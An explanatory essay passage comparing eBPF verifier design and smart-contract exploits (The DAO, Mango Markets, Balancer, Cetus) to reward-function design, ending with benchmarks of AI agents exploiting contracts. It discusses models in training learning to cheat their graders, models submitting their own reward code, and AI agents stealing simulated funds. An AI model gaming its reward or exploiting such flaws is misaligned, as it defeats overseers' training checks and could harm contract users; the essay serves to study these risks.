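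Suppose the known bits show that a number is exactly 15, while its recorded range is 0 to 15. When the program tested whether the number was at most 10, an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining this with the known bits gave a range from 15 to 10. The verifier then reset the range to "any value" and went on analyzing code that could never run, which could lead it to reject a correct program. Errors of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one case, valid networking programs failed to load after a restart, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

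Vishwanathan and colleagues fix this by checking whether any number fits both the range and the known bits. If the range is 5 to 11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12, the next allowed number after 5 is 12, which is outside the range, so the branch is impossible. They used Lean and the solver Z3 to prove that the function for finding the next allowed number is correct, and Linux has adopted it. The full check adds an average of 1.48% to the verifier's work.

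*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025 and found the largest share in the run-time system, which includes helper functions and shared data, and a smaller share in the verifier. These counts don't measure severity, and one soundness bug in the verifier can undermine the protection for every program. Still, the result suggests that a team should review the outside functions its restricted programs can call at least as carefully as the checker.

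Relaxed rules can also cause harm without any error in the verifier. Originally, a program could read stack memory only after writing to it, but Linux now exempts privileged tracing programs. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a program that recorded shell commands in a buffer and sent out the whole buffer, including the part it hadn't written to. With short commands, every record the researchers observed contained values that looked like kernel addresses. The paper describes nine classes of bug that pass the verifier, including this one.

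### Proofs from outside the kernel

*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposes letting users supply proofs so that Linux can accept more programs without a more sophisticated verifier. When the verifier can't show that an access is safe, it generates a formula stating that the program reaches the access and the safety condition fails. An SMT solver outside the kernel searches for a proof that this is impossible, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. The solver can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000. With this change, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected.

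Sun argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier because its 50 rules are independent, so adding one doesn't break the others. That is a good argument for a small core, but the core still has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker, including invalid algebraic rules and steps that it accepted without checking. They showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept any unsafe program.

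Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It stores its rewrite rules as data, so developers can add a rule by proving only that rule correct. Overall, Keel also ran 1.3 times as fast as the unproved checker. The guarantee still depends on other software, including the C compiler and the part of the verifier that writes the formula.

*Kops* (2026) applies a similar idea to new operations. Each operation comes with a sequence of instructions that the existing verifier can check, and with faster machine code for the processor. Lean proofs show that the two have the same effect. A reward language could likewise require each new function to have a definition in the existing language, so that the analyzer could read that definition even if training ran a faster version.

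Some features can't come with such proofs, but developers can still state which checks happen before a program runs and which happen while it runs. *Fast, Flexible, and Practical* does this for kernel extensions. Static analysis checks how they use the kernel's own resources, while run-time mechanisms handle their private memory and termination. Maintainers could also count the escape hatches, as Starovoitov did in the 2024 talk, and require a review of each new one. For a reward language, the review could record which inputs a function reads and whether its result is bounded.

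### The case for growth

Starovoitov regards the growth as the purpose of the project. *The journey of BPF from restricted C language towards extended and safe C* (Starovoitov, 2022) presents eBPF as a safer form of C rather than a weaker one. A version that still banned loops would have been easier to check, but many current users would have had to write ordinary kernel modules, which no verifier checks. The kernel no longer establishes every limit before a program runs, but it still ends programs that run too long.

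This is a strong argument for eBPF as protection against mistakes, but a weaker one for eBPF as protection against hostile programs. Developers once hoped to provide both, but Jia and colleagues report that eBPF's developers no longer try to support users without special privileges, because of the approach's inherent limits. Such users still face the old 4,096-instruction limit, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

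Protection against mistakes may be enough for a reward language if engineers write the reward and the agent only supplies numbers, but probably not if a model in training can submit its own code.

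## Smart contracts: payment rules in code under attack

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, and it pays whoever meets its conditions. Linux can reserve eBPF for trusted users, but a smart contract has to withstand attacks from anyone, since anyone can usually read its code and send it inputs. It resembles a reward function whose optimizers are strangers with a financial motive.

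The comparison between smart contracts and reward functions has limits. A team that finds a fault in a reward function can stop training, fix the code and start again, losing some computing time. A contract pays out real money, and its owners often can't change the code once it is deployed. Attackers can also rehearse on a private copy and wait for the best moment, whereas an agent in training has to come across an exploit while exploring. But the harm from a contract theft ends with the loss, while a model that learns to cheat its grader may go on to misbehave in other tasks.

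### The DAO: paying before updating the balance

The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. On June 17, 2016, an attacker began to drain it and took about 3.6 million ether, worth at least $50 million. In outline, the faulty code did this:

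```python
def withdraw(user):
    amount = balance[user]
    send(user, amount)      # may run the recipient's code
    balance[user] = 0
```

On Ethereum, a payment can go to another contract and run that contract's code. If that code calls `withdraw` again before the last line has run, the balance still shows the full amount and the fund pays a second time. Someone who deposited 10 ether could keep withdrawing 10 more. Swapping the last two lines removes the fault, and static analyzers now routinely warn about payments made before the balance is updated.

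The investors got their money back only because most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger. In July 2016 they adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

### Mango Markets: a false price in correct code

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on another blockchain, Solana. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

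Suppose a contract lends up to half the value of a borrower's collateral. Someone who deposits a million tokens at $0.04 each can borrow $20,000. If the reported price rises to $0.60, the limit becomes $300,000. If the borrower takes the full amount and the price then falls back to $0.04, the contract holds $40,000 of collateral against a $300,000 loan, and the borrower has no financial reason to repay. A proof that the contract never lends more than half the collateral's value would still be valid, because "value" here means value at the reported price. The price feed has the same role as a reward machine's labelling function.

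Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but on May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. The platform had also measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

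The acquittal was a rare victory for supporters of "code is law", the idea that anything a contract's code permits is allowed, but it did not go that far. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court did not consider Mango's own rules relevant to trades on other platforms. The court judged the alleged manipulation there by its effect on the broader market.

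Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed in December 2025 they pointed to Mango's user guide, which said that borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also compared the contract to the software that banks use to approve loans. Separately, TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Eisenberg had returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's members. A learning algorithm has only the number that the reward function returns, whereas a court can consult a user guide or ask what people normally mean by "borrow".

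### Balancer: rounding errors that added up

Balancer is an exchange whose pools hold several tokens each and set prices by formula. Investors in a pool receive shares in it, which they can also trade. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained pools in version 2 of the exchange on nine blockchain networks. Balancer's post-mortem put the loss at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at more than $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied the code.

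Contracts on these networks calculate in whole numbers of tiny units, often a billionth of a billionth of a token, so they have to round. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give typical numbers from the attack. A trader asks for 17 units of a token, which the pool multiplies by an exchange rate of about 1.058 to get 17.988. The pool rounds this down to 17, so it calculates the price from an amount about 5.5% too small. With 17 million units, the same rounding loses only about one part in 19 million.

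Seventeen units are worth practically nothing, so the error matters only if the pool is almost empty. The attackers nearly emptied it by trading borrowed pool shares for its tokens. They then made repeated small trades at slightly too low a price, which reduced the pool's calculated value. If each trade lowers that value by 1%, 69 trades cut it in half. The lower value made the shares cheap, so the attackers could repay the ones they had borrowed for much less than the tokens they had taken were worth.

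The programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that they expected its impact to be minimal. An earlier version of the comment added that there was no error unless another function was overridden. In July 2021, a new type of pool overrode that function to include exchange rates, and the type that attackers later drained did the same in September 2021. No tool enforced the safety condition because it existed only as an English comment. A run-time check that the multiplication left no remainder would probably have failed the first time somebody tested a new pool with realistic rates.

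Four security firms had reviewed version 2, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin's two audits in 2021 covered pools without the override. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that in October 2021 the firm's auditors reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool. They could not establish whether anyone could exploit it, so they marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that were later attacked, but the mathematical library was outside their scope.

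Auditors of an earlier version of Balancer had faced the same difficulty. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit* rated rounding errors against the pool as low severity. It added that exploiting them might be profitable "under extreme conditions", but an attacker can create those conditions on purpose.

Whether anyone could intervene depended on choices made when the pools were set up. According to SecurityWeek, the attack mainly affected pools whose pause window had expired. Balancer protected $19.3 million by pausing newer pools. That sum is part of the $45.7 million that the post-mortem counts as protected or recovered, so the attackers may have kept more than the $75.4 million that AMBCrypto gets by subtraction. Some networks also stepped in. ForkLog reports that Berachain's operators halted the whole network to change its software, and that Sonic Labs froze wallets linked to the suspected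 attacker.

### What the proofs about Balancer covered

One of the four reviews used formal proofs. Certora, a company that translates contracts and written rules into formulas for SMT solvers, examined the affected type of pool in 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) states that the code is correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two teams had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the main properties it had proved:

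- The users' pool shares never add up to more than the recorded total.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Both properties can hold during a theft. If a pool has 100 shares and 100 coins, and a trader takes out 1 coin more than the payment covers, the pool is left with 99 coins. The users still hold 100 shares, the recorded total is still 100, and nobody has created new ones. But each share is backed by 0.99 coins instead of 1.

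In hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have exposed the fault. The first, which the example violates, is that no operation may lower the value of a share. The second is that swapping one token for another and back must never leave the trader with more than before. A violation of the second property is a loop with a positive total, like picking up and dropping the coffee in the reward machine.

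Even writing the missing swap rule might not have been enough. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simpler stand-ins to make the proofs feasible, and it concedes that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. If the stand-ins left out the rounding, the prover could have accepted the swap rule too. Certora did prove the rule for version 3 of Balancer, but only for a simplified pool, because the real calculations were too complex for the prover. The team added tests for what the proofs did not cover.

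Similarly, Trail of Bits considers the industry's rule of thumb, that rounding must favor the protocol, insufficient when a user combines several operations. It recommends writing down every property that rounding must preserve, then testing those properties with fuzzing as well as proofs. In 2021 its auditors rated the arithmetic in Balancer's code "moderate", but they would now rate arithmetic without a comprehensive rounding strategy "weak".

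### Gas limits running time

Every computer that checks the Ethereum ledger has to repeat the contracts' calculations, so an endless loop would block them all. Ethereum prevents this by charging for each operation in units called gas. An addition costs 3 units. The user sets a gas limit for each transaction and pays for the gas. If the gas runs out, the network cancels everything the transaction did but keeps the fee. In December 2025 Ethereum also capped each transaction at 2^24 units, or about 16.8 million, enough for at most 5.6 million additions.

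Gas guarantees that every transaction ends, even though the language has loops and recursion. The limit is enforced at run time, like the timed loops in eBPF, so nobody has to analyze the program first. But gas makes questions about payments only slightly easier to answer, because there are still far too many inputs to try. The contract also stores data between transactions, so a calculation can continue for as many transactions as somebody will pay for. If storage were unlimited, Rice's theorem would rule out a tool that decides for every contract whether some sequence of calls lets a user withdraw too much. Gas didn't prevent The DAO's loss either, because the attacker could send one transaction after another, each within the limit.

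The gas limit can itself cause a failure. In 2016, a gambling contract called GovernMental owed a player a jackpot of about 1,100 ether, but it had to clear a long list of earlier players before it could pay. Clearing the list needed more gas than the network then allowed in one transaction, so the payment got stuck.

### Languages designed to prevent such losses

Most contracts on Ethereum are written in Solidity, a general-purpose language apart from the gas limit. Several teams have designed languages that forbid more.

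| Language | What it forbids | What its tools can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Vyper | recursion, loops without a fixed maximum, embedded machine code | an upper limit on gas |
| Clarity | recursion, loops without a fixed maximum, re-entering a contract that is still running | types and an upper limit on running cost |
| Scilla | general loops and recursion, calling other contracts in the middle of a step | which variables hold money, and how gas use grows with the input |
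| Move | copying or silently discarding a coin | that coins obey this rule, plus any properties that someone specifies for its prover |

Clarity and Scilla rule out The DAO's fault by design. Clarity cancels a call that would re-enter a running contract, and Scilla sends payments as messages after the contract has finished its own step. Clarity also lets users attach conditions to a transaction, such as "at most 10 tokens may leave my account", and the network cancels any transaction that breaks its conditions. These conditions protect a user from a faulty contract even if nobody has analyzed it.

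Vyper allows re-entry but offers a lock that blocks a second call until the first has finished. Three versions of the compiler from 2021 gave each function its own lock, even when functions were supposed to share one, so an attacker could start in one function and re-enter through another. In July 2023 attackers used this to take roughly $70 million from pools on the exchange Curve, some of which was later returned. The contracts' source code was correct, so an auditor who read only that code would have missed the fault.

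In Move, a coin has a special type that lets a program transfer it but not duplicate it, and a checker enforces this before the contract runs. Even so, Cetus, an exchange written in Move on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on May 22, 2025, nearly twice what Balancer lost.

The cause was a wrong constant in a library function that multiplies a number x by 2^64 by shifting its binary digits 64 places to the left. The result has to fit into 256 bits, so the function should reject any x of 2^192 or more, but it rejected only numbers above 2^256 − 2^192. For example, x = 2^192 + 5 passes the check, and the correct result would be 2^256 + 5 · 2^64. The highest binary digit doesn't fit, so the function returns only 5 · 2^64. Cetus used this function to calculate how much an investor had to deposit, so the attacker got an enormous stake in a pool for a single unit of a token. The attacker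 then exchanged the stake for other people's deposits.

Move normally stops a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but a left shift drops the bits that don't fit. No coin was copied in the Cetus theft, so Move's guarantee about coins held. The theft is still a counterexample to the claim that a safer language prevents large thefts. A solver could have found the error from a one-line specification that the function either stops or returns exactly x · 2^64. The value x = 2^192 passes the function's check but violates this specification, because the function returns 0.

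As with Balancer, people limited the damage by overriding the system. Sui's operators blocked the attacker's transactions, freezing about $162 million, and later voted to return the money.

Total losses don't show which language is safest. Solidity contracts have held far more money for longer than contracts in the other four languages, so thieves have had more to steal. A fair comparison would need losses per dollar deposited, sorted by cause, because stolen passwords and keys have little to do with the language. The individual cases suggest that a language can rule out re-entry or duplicated coins in every contract written in it, but can't ensure that a contract uses the right price or constant.

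### AI agents that find the flaws

Smart contracts are a convenient test of AI agents' ability to attack software, because researchers can run an attack on a simulated blockchain and measure how much money it steals. The AI company Anthropic introduced SCONE-bench for this purpose in 2025, citing the Balancer theft as an example of what an exploit can do. The benchmark consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent's score is the value of the funds it steals in the simulation.

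The most informative results concern 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025, because the models were unlikely to have read about those attacks in training. CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for a simulated $4.6 million. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* quotes the researchers, who call this sum a lower bound on the economic harm that such abilities could enable. A few contracts that hold a lot of money can make up most of a dollar total, so the share of contracts exploited, 56%, is probably the better measure of skill.

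Agents also searched 2,849 newly published contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, GPT-5's simulated thefts brought in $3,694, while running the model cost about $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit averaged $109 per exploit. Because this margin is so small, halving the cost of computation would raise the total profit about ninefold, from $218 to $1,956.

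EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests defense as well as attack. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious vulnerabilities, fewer than the 120 reported at launch. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* explains the scoring, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best results at launch.

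| Task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | the agent reports a vulnerability on the benchmark's list | Claude Opus 4.6, 45.6% |
| Patch | the repaired contract still passes its tests, and the known exploit fails | GPT-5.3-Codex, 41.5% |
| Exploit | the attack works on a local blockchain | GPT-5.3-Codex, 72% |

The three percentages are not directly comparable, because the patching and exploiting tasks use smaller sets of vulnerabilities than the detection task. Still, it makes sense that detection lags, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can see at once whether an attack has worked, whereas an auditor has to find every flaw. In the detection task, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw.

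The benchmark's detection score is the share of listed vulnerabilities that an agent finds, so false alarms about anything else don't lower it. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and judged that at least four of the vulnerabilities labeled as severe can't be exploited in practice. An agent gets credit for reporting these false alarms and loses points for correctly dismissing them. The patching score relies on tests, so it has the same gaps as the graders for coding models.

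In Anthropic's 2026 tests on an updated SCONE-bench, Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model tested. Anthropic expects that developing exploits will require significantly less expertise as models this capable become widely available. A clean audit of a contract that nobody can change therefore gives less assurance over time. Balancer's rounding error was public for four years before anyone profited from it on this scale, and an agent can now search old code for similar errors at little cost. Developers can run the same agents on a contract before they publish it, while they can still correct it.
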